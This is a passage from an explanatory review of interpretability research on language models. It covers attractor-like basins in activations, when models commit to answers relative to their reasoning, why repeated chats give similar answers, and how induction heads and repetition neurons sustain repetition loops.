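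Any value of p above 2 matters for the theory, even an extra 5%. When p is exactly 2, the shape of one ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, determines the model's sensitivity in every direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an ellipsoid has only 4,096 axes, so it can't have a separate peak of sensitivity for each feature in a larger set, such as 65,536 features. This limit doesn't apply when p is above 2.

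The true value of p may also be higher, because the concept directions are only estimates of the features the model uses. In a toy network whose features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 with directions that were moderately off.

A direction can have a high p without being a feature, though. Preliminary searches for the directions with the highest p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The plateaus may also have another cause, such as a general robustness that models learn in training. This test found plateaus in a Gemma model, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as the exception. The disagreement could come from the version of Gemma or from the tests, which disturb activations differently.

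If error correction works this way, it probably isn't what keeps a model stuck. It would suppress meaningless noise but still let the model respond to changes in concepts, such as when a user asks for something else.

### Basins around real activations

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) asked whether activations from real text sit in special places. For comparison, they made synthetic activations, some with the same averages and correlations as real ones. They drew a circle through two activations, sent every point on it through several layers, and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up.

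The team uses "basin" for a stretch of the circle where the layers spread neighbouring points less than they do on either side. Earlier work on attractors also used the word, including work on Hopfield networks, a model of memory from 1982. But a low rate of spreading over a few layers doesn't establish that the points end up in the same attractor.

Two real activations typically had a ridge between them, where the layers strongly spread points apart, while synthetic pairs mostly shared one basin. Ridge height alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

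This counts against the idea that layers draw different inputs together. The real activations came from randomly chosen places in randomly chosen documents, and the layers kept them apart. A basin of this kind protects one activation from small errors without bringing unrelated texts to a common state.

The team found larger basins when they looked along particular directions. In Llama, English, Chinese and Greek text each had a basin, and the English one was by far the largest. The team reasoned that steering from English to Chinese should work best when it moves each activation to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. They tested this on web text from outside the data used for tuning. Compared with the best fixed steering strength, the method raised the share of top predictions that were Chinese from 74.8% to 77.9% and lowered the share that were clearly not Chinese from 8.2% to 6.6%. The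 gain is modest, but the team had predicted it from the basin picture.

There were also signs that the layers repair synthetic activations. Real activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, while synthetic ones often shrank at first, then grew at closer to the normal rate as they passed through more layers. The team takes this to mean that the layers move synthetic activations into more natural regions. This evidence is indirect, since two activations can grow at the same rate in quite different regions.

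### Concepts as attractors

Chytas and Singh make a bolder claim in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*. They propose that the layers act as contracting maps, which bring any two points closer together, and that each concept has its own attractor. To model one concept, they look for a single rule that, applied several times, carries the activations from before the first layer to where they are at a later layer:

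h → Mh + t

M is a table of numbers and t is a fixed shift. This is the many-dimensional version of x → 0.5x + 1, which approaches 2 from any starting number when applied repeatedly.

The fitting method requires M to be contracting. Every contracting rule of this form has exactly one attractor, so the fitted rule would have one even if the model's layers did not. Evidence that the layers have an attractor would have to come from how closely the rule matches the real activations and how much the distances between related prompts shrink. The main text says the distances shrink a great deal but gives no figures.

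In their practical tests, the "attractor" is usually just the average activation at one layer for examples of a concept. The best layer differs by concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was layer 24 for fictional worlds, 19 for programming languages and 27 for natural languages. When they converted the averages into words, Harry Potter's gave "Hogwarts" and "wizard", and The Lord of the Rings' gave "Auckland", which the prompts had not mentioned.

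These averages turned out to be useful:

- To make a model withhold information about certain invented authors, they blocked any reply whose activation was too similar to an author's average. On the hardest version of the test, the overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.7 to 19.5 out of 100, and the model's score on other questions slipped only from 62.7 to 61.3. A rival method that needs training cut the overlap to 6.9.
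- Subtracting the average activation of toxic text at layer 16 cut a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, though the overlap with the reference text also fell, from 73.2 to 61.3.
- Adding the average for a programming language at layer 19 made the model translate code into that language without an instruction to translate.
- When they asked for facts about famous people, disturbing the averages gave varied answers that were more often true, by about 20 percentage points, than the answers they got by raising the temperature.

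All of these results could occur without an attractor. Blocking a topic only requires that its activations resemble one another, and adding or subtracting an average is ordinary steering. Both would work even in a model whose layers never brought two activations closer together.

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) measured, with better controls, whether related prompts converge. In GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, the representations of prompts from the same category, such as animals, moved closer together in the middle-to-late layers. The effect dropped to about zero when the category labels were random, so the convergence depends on meaning and isn't an accident of geometry. But like the clusters of fictional worlds, this convergence would also appear in a model that only sorts its inputs by topic.

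### Do disturbances fade or grow?

A more direct test is to move an activation off its path through the layers and see if it comes back. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) did this in Llama 3.1 8B. It reduced the activation's path to the two directions that captured most of its variation, then "teleported" the activation to various points on that plane.

Their abstract describes attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but the detailed results only partly match that description. Activations recovered best when disturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23, a range that extends well into the upper half of the model. Those disturbed at layer 0 often ended up far from their normal path. Those disturbed at layer 31 did even worse, but that is the last layer, so they had almost no further processing in which to recover. The experiment also tracked recovery in a two-dimensional projection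 of a 4,096-dimensional space, so an activation could appear to recover while remaining far from its normal path in other dimensions.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) gives cleaner evidence of fading. It added a steering vector to the residual stream and found that the extra amount along that vector decayed roughly exponentially over the following layers. Growth in the rest of the activation doesn't explain this decay, though it can make a disturbance seem to fade. If an activation becomes four times as long while the added vector stays the same size, the runs with and without the vector look more alike, although nothing has removed the disturbance. The disturbance could still have turned into a change in some other direction, but the activation as a whole also became more similar to the undisturbed one.

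Other measurements suggest that the layers push different inputs apart. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) found that small disturbances mostly shrank in shallow layers and clearly grew in deeper ones. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each through GPT-2 Medium. The activations travelled along a common path, as one would expect with an attractor, but they spread out more with each layer. Strings of random tokens followed a similar but separate path near the one for real text. With random weights, the paths were nearly straight and parallel, so the shape of the common path comes from training.

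Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure the distance or the angle between activations, and a claim that they "converge" is unclear unless it specifies which. Suppose some layers turn the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) into (40, 2) and (40, −2). The distance between them doubles from 2 to 4, but the angle halves, from about 11° to about 6°, so they point in more similar directions. The angle often matters more for the output because the model rescales the final activation before scoring tokens.

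The direction of a disturbance also matters. The steering vectors, the tiny random changes and the differences between passages of *Walden* are different kinds of disturbance, and the work on error correction gives good reason to expect layers to respond to them differently.

### Why attention makes tokens cluster

The strongest mathematical case for attractors in transformers concerns attention. Geshkovski and co-authors studied an idealised model that has attention but no feed-forward parts. Each token is a point on a sphere, and depth is continuous, like time. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews the results. In the simplest version, token i moves according to:

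dxᵢ/dt = P( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ ), where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ)

Every token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, and P keeps it on the sphere. The dot product xᵢ · xⱼ is 1 when two tokens point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so similar tokens get more weight in each other's averages. A larger β increases the difference. A token pointing the same way gets 2.7 times the weight of one at right angles when β = 1, and 148 times the weight when β = 5.

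Geshkovski and co-authors proved that under broad conditions the tokens gather into clusters, and in the simplest cases they all end at a single point. When β is large, several clusters form first and can last for an exponentially long time before they merge. A real model has only a few dozen layers, so if it followed this theory it would probably finish before the clusters merged. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) analyses a similar idealised system and finds that clusters form from a random start only if attention is sharper than a threshold.

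The points that cluster in this theory are the tokens of one text, so it predicts that the words of a prompt become alike inside the model, not that two different prompts arrive at the same state. A model in which all tokens had merged would be useless, because it would make the same prediction after every word.

The theory doesn't fully describe trained models. Farid measured how well the tokens in GPT-2 lined up, on a scale where 1 means they all point the same way. With random weights, the average over 20 prompts rose from 0.19 to 0.80 across the 12 layers, much as the theory predicts. With trained weights, the average was already 0.81 before the first layer applied any attention, and it then stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 rather than rising steadily.

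In a separate experiment on Pythia models, Farid found that training made each layer stretch small differences more. Neighbouring layers also became less aligned in the directions they stretched, so the stretching doesn't necessarily build up from one layer to the next. Both experiments suggest that training works against the collapse that attention alone would produce, which makes sense for a model that has to tell its inputs apart.

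### Applying the three tests

The best evidence is on whether the effect of a small push fades. Plateaus appear in many model families, and injected vectors shrink over later layers. However, the fading depends on the direction of the push and its location in the model.

There is also decent evidence that leaving such a state takes a larger push. As one prompt is gradually blended into another, the final activation stays near the first prompt's until the blend passes a boundary, then moves quickly towards the second's. Finlayson and colleagues' ridges also fit this pattern.

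It is more doubtful that different starting points converge, and nobody has shown that the layers bring a wide range of inputs to one state. Blends of two activations move towards the nearer original, and prompts about the same subject become more alike, but unrelated prompts remain distinct.

Even a perfect plateau would not show that the layers pull different inputs towards the same internal state. Rounding 6.8 to 7 also ignores small changes, but it happens once, and nothing then holds the number at 7. Different states can also produce the same output. If a model's last step uses only the first of two numbers, the activations (3, 7) and (3, −7) lead to the same token although they are 14 apart. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) suggests that the target of the computation may be a region where the output stays the same, and that many different paths can end there.

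A pass through the layers is also too short to meet the strict definition of an attractor, since it has only 6 to about 100 steps by Farid's count. The larger problem with using such a pull to explain repetition is that every new token starts a new pass from the first layer. A strong pull within each pass could make the choice of one token very stable, but it couldn't by itself make the model choose the same thing 50 tokens later. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) looks for attractors in the movement across tokens when models make up answers.

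One of Finlayson and colleagues' experiments comes close to connecting the two kinds of movement. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and pushed the activation into the basin typical of refusals, but only at the first token of the reply. The model refused to answer, and the activations of later tokens mostly fell in the refusal basin too.

So a single push had an effect that lasted for the rest of the reply. But after the push, the model was continuing a reply that had begun as a refusal, and in training text such replies usually continue as refusals. Its attention heads could also still retrieve the altered activation from the first token. To separate these explanations, one could give an undisturbed model the same question and the first few words of the refusal. If it continued to refuse, those words alone would be enough to sustain the refusal.

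## When does a model settle on an answer, and does asking again help?

In the refusal experiment, a single intervention at the first token was enough to change the whole reply. Other answers may become fixed later, or before the model writes anything. Researchers use "commitment" for the point after which a model's preferred answer no longer changes, whether or not the model has written it yet.

Researchers use two methods to measure when a model settles on an answer. They can stop the model partway through and calculate how likely it would be to give each answer at that point. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the eventual answer from an activation.

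### Stopping the model early

For yes-or-no questions, the first method needs only one number. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, four numbers and asked whether their sum was even. The model had to write five lines, ending with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". After each token, the team calculated:

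δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Here P(yes) is the probability that the model's next words would be a "yes" verdict. If δ is 0, the two verdicts are equally likely. If δ is 2, "yes" is 7.4 times as likely as "no" and has 88% of their combined probability. The team counted the model as committed from the first token where δ favored its eventual answer by at least 2, provided that answer never fell behind afterward.

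On average, the verdict appeared after 43 tokens, and the model had committed about 17 tokens earlier. The lead was similar when the team reworded the instructions or changed the answer words. On 64 questions about whether one sum was larger than another, the verdict came after about 37 tokens and the model committed 31 tokens before it, almost as soon as it started writing. It got 10 of these questions wrong, and in 8 of the 10 it had committed to the wrong answer before writing it. So δ tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

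These leads come from rigid templates at temperature zero, and they were shorter in a stricter version of the test. The definition can only be applied after a run ends, since a lead of 2 partway through may still reverse.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied much longer reasoning. They had gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model solve competition maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Then they cut off each piece of reasoning after its first sentence, its second, and so on. Each time, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded the model's answer and its confidence.

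Confidence usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of maths problems, the largest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The team calls the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. Gemma reached it after only 13–23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before the boundary, the models were often confident in a wrong answer and then abandoned it. After it, they kept hedging and rechecking but didn't change their answer.

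To test whether the text after the boundary affects the answer, the team altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on harder maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut the reasoning off there, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after it, the answer stayed the same in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

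The team concludes that text after the boundary has little to no influence on the answer. That goes further than the numbers do.

 

In the second test, the model could still recover its answer from the intact working in the context. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model does use the later text. That text normally contains nothing that contradicts the answer.

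The sample also leaves out problems the model could solve without reasoning, and the added phrase may push a model to name an answer it would otherwise have revised.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

On some questions, a probe can predict the answer before the reasoning starts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, put yes-or-no questions to five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. One task was to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the team recorded the activation at the colon. They averaged these activations over runs that ended in "yes" and over runs that ended in "no", then subtracted:

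w = average(yes) − average(no)

The probe scores a new run by how closely its activation points along w. The team graded the probe by the chance that a random "yes" run scores higher than a random "no" run, which is 0.5 for guessing. This chance was 0.81–1.00 on three of the four tasks, but only 0.69–0.88 on the fourth, logical deduction. Reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models were probably still working out the answer as they wrote.

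Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when the team substituted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, the models often switched to that answer. On questions about anachronisms, more than half of the answers flipped in every model, even though the probes there were almost perfect. So a model can form an answer in advance and still change it because of the reasoning it reads.

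Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, tested a question that models tend to get wrong. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The user must drive because the car has to be there. In 210 runs across five set-ups, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Nine of the 10 correct answers came when the model reasoned first, but even then it was wrong at least 85% of the time.

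Jo looked for the answer inside the model using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's output was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% for activations from unrelated prompts. Those 15 include 5 of the 6 runs in which the model went on to recommend driving. The model can't have committed to walking in those five, so the oracle was detecting a leaning at most.

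The oracle's answers also depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. In a check on activations from the recommendation itself, it detected "walk" in only 2 of 16 runs when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give, but in 11 of 16 when Jo asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive.

### What a probe can prove

An accurate probe shows that an activation contains enough information to predict the answer, but not that the model uses that information.

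In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the direction in which the model stored its answer depended on the prompt's wording. They trained probes to estimate δ, and on familiar prompt formats the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.93–0.96. On reworded instructions that a probe had not seen, the correlation fell to about 0.4. A probe trained on several formats together did well on all of them, so the information was present each time.

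Steering along a probe's direction tests whether that direction affects the answer. Cox and colleagues added the direction, w, to the activations at every token as the models reasoned, and this flipped answers more often than adding vectors of the same size at right angles to w. In one case, the model justified its new answer by inventing the premise that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different vectors have the same effect on the output, so success with one direction doesn't show that the model itself relies on it. An answer that a probe can read may also be hard to change. When Zhang and colleagues steered their model, δ shifted slightly but the final answer rarely flipped.

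A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the answer. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, published in April 2026, Akarlar gave the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B 61 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences. Some concerned real facts, some contained a false premise, and some mentioned things that don't exist. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted how often the model would go wrong, with a correlation of 0.78. But the probe had mostly learned to recognise the type of prompt, since the correlation within each type was only 0.45 for facts, −0.05 for invented things and −0.20 for false premises.

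### Spoiling right answers and rescuing wrong ones

Akarlar's main experiment, which used patching, is the most direct attempt to show that a wrong answer is an attractor. Akarlar first sampled 20 continuations of each prompt at temperature 0.7 and sorted them by searching for expected words. For 27 of the 61 prompts, at least two continuations were right and at least two were wrong. For example, the model sometimes completed a sentence about the capital of Myanmar with Naypyidaw and sometimes with Yangon, the former capital.

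Runs of the same prompt that ended in right and wrong answers began with identical probabilities. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, those probabilities differed sharply as soon as the model had written one token. Akarlar interprets this as a sudden entry into one of two basins. However, any language model would behave this way, because the probabilities can differ between runs of the same prompt only after the texts differ.

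To patch a wrong run, Akarlar replaced the activation at its first new token with the one from a right run of the same prompt, then let the model continue. Akarlar also patched right runs with activations from wrong ones, and repeated both procedures at each of the 28 layers. Every condition had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

| Patch | Success at the best layer | Average over all layers |
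|---|---|---|
| Right run made wrong | 87.5% (layer 20) | 68.5% |
| Wrong run made right | 33.3% (layer 24) | 16.0% |

Akarlar concludes that a wrong answer sits in a stable basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. But when Akarlar sampled again without a patch, only 10.4% of the answers were right. If a patch only made the run draw a fresh answer at those odds, it would rescue about 10% of wrong runs and spoil up to 90% of right ones. That gap is even larger than the one Akarlar found, and it would appear without any basin.

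A run that has already written a good first token presumably has better odds, but we don't know how much better because the spoiling experiment had no matched control. Akarlar did run controls for rescue. Activations from a right run of a different prompt rescued 12.5% of wrong runs, and so did activations from another wrong run of the same prompt. A matching control for spoiling would patch a right run with activations from another right run, or from an unrelated prompt, and count how often it went wrong. If that also happened in about 70% of trials, the patches would be spoiling answers merely by disturbing the model. The paper instead compares the spoiling rate with the 10.4% baseline, which is a rate of right answers.

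The peak figures are also uncertain, because each comes from the best of 28 layers, with few trials per layer. If the true rescue rate were 16% at every layer, the best layer would still reach 33% in more than half of such experiments. Likewise, if the true spoiling rate were 68.5% at every layer, the best would reach 87.5% more than half the time. Repeat measurements at layer 20 varied about as much as expected from noise. In three separate sweeps, rescue succeeded in 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of trials, while spoiling succeeded in 87.5% in one sweep and about 58% in the others.

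Rescue may also be hard because patching changes an activation but leaves the wrong token in the text. If the model has written "Yangon", every later token can still attend to it. Patching four tokens in a row instead of one raised the rescue rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, which Akarlar interprets as evidence that escaping a basin takes sustained intervention. But longer patching also raised the spoiling rate, from 58.3% to 75.0%. A cleaner test would swap the wrong token for the right one and let the model recompute its activations. If the run then stayed correct, the wrong token had been keeping it on the wrong answer.

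One preliminary result looks more like an attractor. Akarlar removed from the model's activations a direction associated with wrong answers, and the signal returned within two or three steps. But the model could have rebuilt the signal from the text, which was unchanged.

### Asking again in a new chat

An identical prompt gives the same initial probabilities, so asking again in a new chat only draws another answer from the same distribution. At temperature zero, the model should give the same answer.

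Whether asking again helps depends on how often the model answers correctly. The model in Akarlar's study named the right capital of Myanmar in 3 of 20 runs. At that rate, five new chats have a 56% chance of producing the right answer at least once, but a user who trusts the most common answer will nearly always pick the wrong one. For Jo's car-wash question, which got 10 right answers in 210 runs, the chance of at least one right answer in five attempts is only about 22%.

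Separate attempts can also repeat the same mistakes. Scalena and colleagues compared the wrong guesses that gpt-oss-20b considered before settling on an answer in different runs of the same maths problem. The sets of wrong guesses had a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets.

Asking again in the same chat is different, because the earlier answer is now part of the context.

### The same answer in every chat

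Models can give similar replies even when a request has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, at temperature 1. Like Ko and Geiping, the team turned each reply into a list of numbers. They then measured how closely these lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

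A similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it looks because replies to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They took replies from the original study and measured the similarity of pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so these shared features don't explain all of the similarity.

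For some requests, many models give nearly the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues took 2,150 metaphors for time from 43 models and had an AI model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of them, and a thief, the next most common, in 4.5%. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether models' answers vary less than people's. The team tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

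### How training narrows the choice

A base model is one that has only learned to predict text. Developers then put it through post-training, which includes training on example answers and often on people's preferences between answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these preferences favour familiar text. They write the reward that an answer earns in training as:

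reward = true quality + α · log p_base + noise

Here p_base is the answer's probability under the base model, so a positive α rewards typical answers. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Under the standard training objective, answers of equal quality then end up with probabilities in proportion to:

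p_base^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%. Repeated requests will then mostly produce the first joke, even though no attractor is involved. In the paper's example, five separate requests for a coffee joke produced the same pun about getting mugged.

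Preferences are only part of the explanation. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers release a copy after each training stage. The researchers generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

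| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons before it answers, lost most of its variety before the preference stage began, possibly because its example answers came from only two other models. The Instruct version started from this narrowed model, and training on examples from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that such training can reduce or increase variety, depending on the model and the data.

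Some of the variety was lost because the Think version gave fewer wrong answers. On a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think version 93%. Among correct answers alone, the loss of variety was 83% as large as among all answers on a test of following instructions, and 38% as large on a coding test.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think version answer without reasoning. This restored almost none of the variety, and they conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem on their own. But this was the only such change they tried, and rewording the request does have an effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct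 ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Asking for several answers at once works better. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a method of the same name, which asks a model for, say, five jokes with their probabilities. Across ten or so models, this raised the variety score for jokes from 30 to 62.5 out of 100, and for stories from 22 to 35. At least for jokes, the list matters more than the probabilities, since a plain request for five scored 59. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found verbalized sampling no better overall than simply asking for all the answers together. When a model writes a list, the earlier jokes are in its context, unlike in five separate chats, and a repeat would not fit the request.

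These studies measured texts and probabilities, not activations, so none of them shows that an internal pull causes the sameness of the answers. Repeating an identical prompt starts every new chat from the same point, so it can't show whether different starting points converge. Jiang and colleagues found that reworded requests led to some of the same phrases, but training that favours one answer to a request would also favour that answer when the wording changes.

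The closest work on an internal cause concerns repetition within a single long text. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, found that as a model becomes repetitive, its path from token to token occupies fewer dimensions. When they weakened the most persistent directions in the stored values that attention retrieves from earlier tokens, the share of runs that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56% at temperature 0.7. This is causal evidence that those stored values help sustain repetition. But they measured the path in next-token probabilities, and the stored values come from text the model has already read or written. The result is therefore at least as consistent with the model rereading its own output as with an internal pull toward repetition.

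## Why does repeated text go on repeating?

Researchers have identified several parts of the network that help a model copy its own earlier output, and they have tried to end loops by switching those parts off or hiding the repeated text from the model. Word-for-word loops still occur, and according to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), they are especially visible in long chats, in small models that people run on their own computers, and in models compressed to save memory.

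### How a model copies its own text

Suppose that a model has read "a b c d e c d e c d e", an example from Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*. The obvious next token is "c", because "c" followed "e" both times before. In the standard account, two attention heads in different layers find it together:

- A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, looks up the token just before each position and copies its identity into the activation there. The last two "c"s now carry the information that they come after "e".
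- An induction head, in a later layer, starts from the final "e". It looks up earlier positions that come after an "e", finds those two "c"s, and copies "c" towards the output.

Once the model has written "c", the same lookup leads to "d", then to "e", and the sequence repeats. The lookup works on any text, regardless of its meaning.

Induction heads, which Elhage and co-authors described in 2021, are also useful. In 2022, Olsson and co-authors found that removing them destroys most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt (recounted in Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*).

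One reason a loop could get stronger as it goes on is that each new copy gives the induction head another match. Suppose a three-token loop follows 100 other tokens, and the head gives each matching position 20 times as much attention as each non-matching position. Matches then get 16% of the attention after one copy, 48% after 5 and 74% after 20. Their share can never pass 91%, because each copy also adds two tokens that don't match.

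### Each copy raises the odds of the next

In 2020, Holtzman and co-authors documented how models fall into repetition when they always choose the most likely continuation, and noticed that each repetition made another more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* by repeating a sentence up to 100 times and recording the probability of each word in each copy. For "I love oranges", they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

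One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. The team calls this self-reinforcement. Their 750-million-parameter model was trained on Wikipedia articles, in which only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before, so its training data contained very few such loops.

The researchers tested 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words. Even the random strings became more likely with repetition. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an internal pull, since training seems unlikely to have created a special region for a string of random words. Ordinary sentences, which were more probable to begin with, rose in probability faster and levelled off higher. A model that always picks the most likely token writes highly probable sentences, so it is especially prone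 to repeating its own text.

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated the measurement on 11 newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 200 copies. The odds that the typical token would continue the loop rose steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, rose slowly. After 200 copies, the odds ranged from about 400 to 1 in a Llama model to about 66 million to 1 in a Gemma model.

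A loop survives only if every token in it comes out right, so its chance of continuing is a product:

P(one more copy) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

Here L is the number of tokens in the repeated text, and each q is the probability of one of them. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 99%, the model completes another copy 82% of the time, but ten more copies only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it completes ten more copies 82% of the time. So a small further rise in each token's probability makes a loop last much longer.

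The rule for choosing tokens can also make a loop impossible to leave. With top-p sampling, a common setting, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and discards the rest. If the threshold is 90% and the model gives the loop's next token a probability of 92%, the software keeps only that token, and the 8% chance of choosing a different one drops to zero.

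With this threshold, between 71% and 100% of Chen and Wang's test passages, depending on the model, had no exit at any token during the last ten copies. When the software discarded nothing, every passage had some chance of escape, but that chance was often too small to help in practice. On prompts asking for structured output such as tables, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the length limit in 59 of 360 runs with its developers' recommended settings. That number fell to 53 when nothing was discarded at the same temperature, and to 24 when the temperature was raised from 0.6 to 1.

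### Neurons that respond to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui looked for the parts of a model that drive repetition among its neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward parts. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron, they compared the 30 tokens before the second copy began with the 30 tokens after:

Δ = average activation after − average activation before

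Hiraoka and Inui called the neurons with the largest Δ "repetition neurons". In every model, the last layer had the most, and there was a smaller peak in the middle layers. They suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons produce it.

The neurons became more active as the repetition continued, but this could be just a response to the repeated text. To test whether they also caused repetition, the researchers set their activations to zero once new texts began to repeat. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. So these neurons contribute to repetition, but most loops can continue without them.

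The researchers also turned the neurons up while the models wrote texts that had not been repetitive. This caused more repetition than turning up random neurons, although that caused a good deal too. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the neurons were turned up. It finished its sentence normally, then began to copy sentences it had written before the intervention. The neurons seem to have promoted copying from the context rather than producing any particular text.

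In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons and induction heads both had two peaks at similar depths, but induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In the Pythia and Llama models, their distributions across layers didn't match closely.

Doan and colleagues removed both, separately and together, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted to know what this would cost in in-context learning. They showed the model ten labelled examples, some with a pattern, such as "XHXH", and some without, such as "ZEWF", and then asked it to label a new one. Across five tasks of this kind, the share of patterned examples it labelled correctly changed as follows:

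| Removed | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons, middle layers | −2 to −7 |
| 250 repetition neurons, last layers | −38 to −68 |
| The top 3% of induction heads | −53 to −77 |
| Those heads and the last-layer neurons | worse than −90 on three of the five tasks |

Without its induction heads, the model did better on examples that had no pattern, so part of the fall may come from the model predicting "no pattern" more often.

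Doan and colleagues infer that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. Removing both does more harm than removing either alone, but this doesn't establish that order. If the heads acted only through the neurons, and the neurons depended entirely on the heads, completely removing either would do as much harm as removing both. The extra harm could also mean that the heads and neurons work partly in parallel.

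When the team switched off the last-layer neurons as texts began to repeat, repetition fell by up to 40%. Removing the top induction heads also reduced it sharply, but removing more heads brought some of it back, and even removing random heads reduced repetition slightly. The best compromise was to switch off the middle-layer neurons, which reduced repetition with little loss of in-context learning. This lowered a standard 100-point translation score by less than one point, compared with 4 to 12 points for switching off the last-layer neurons.

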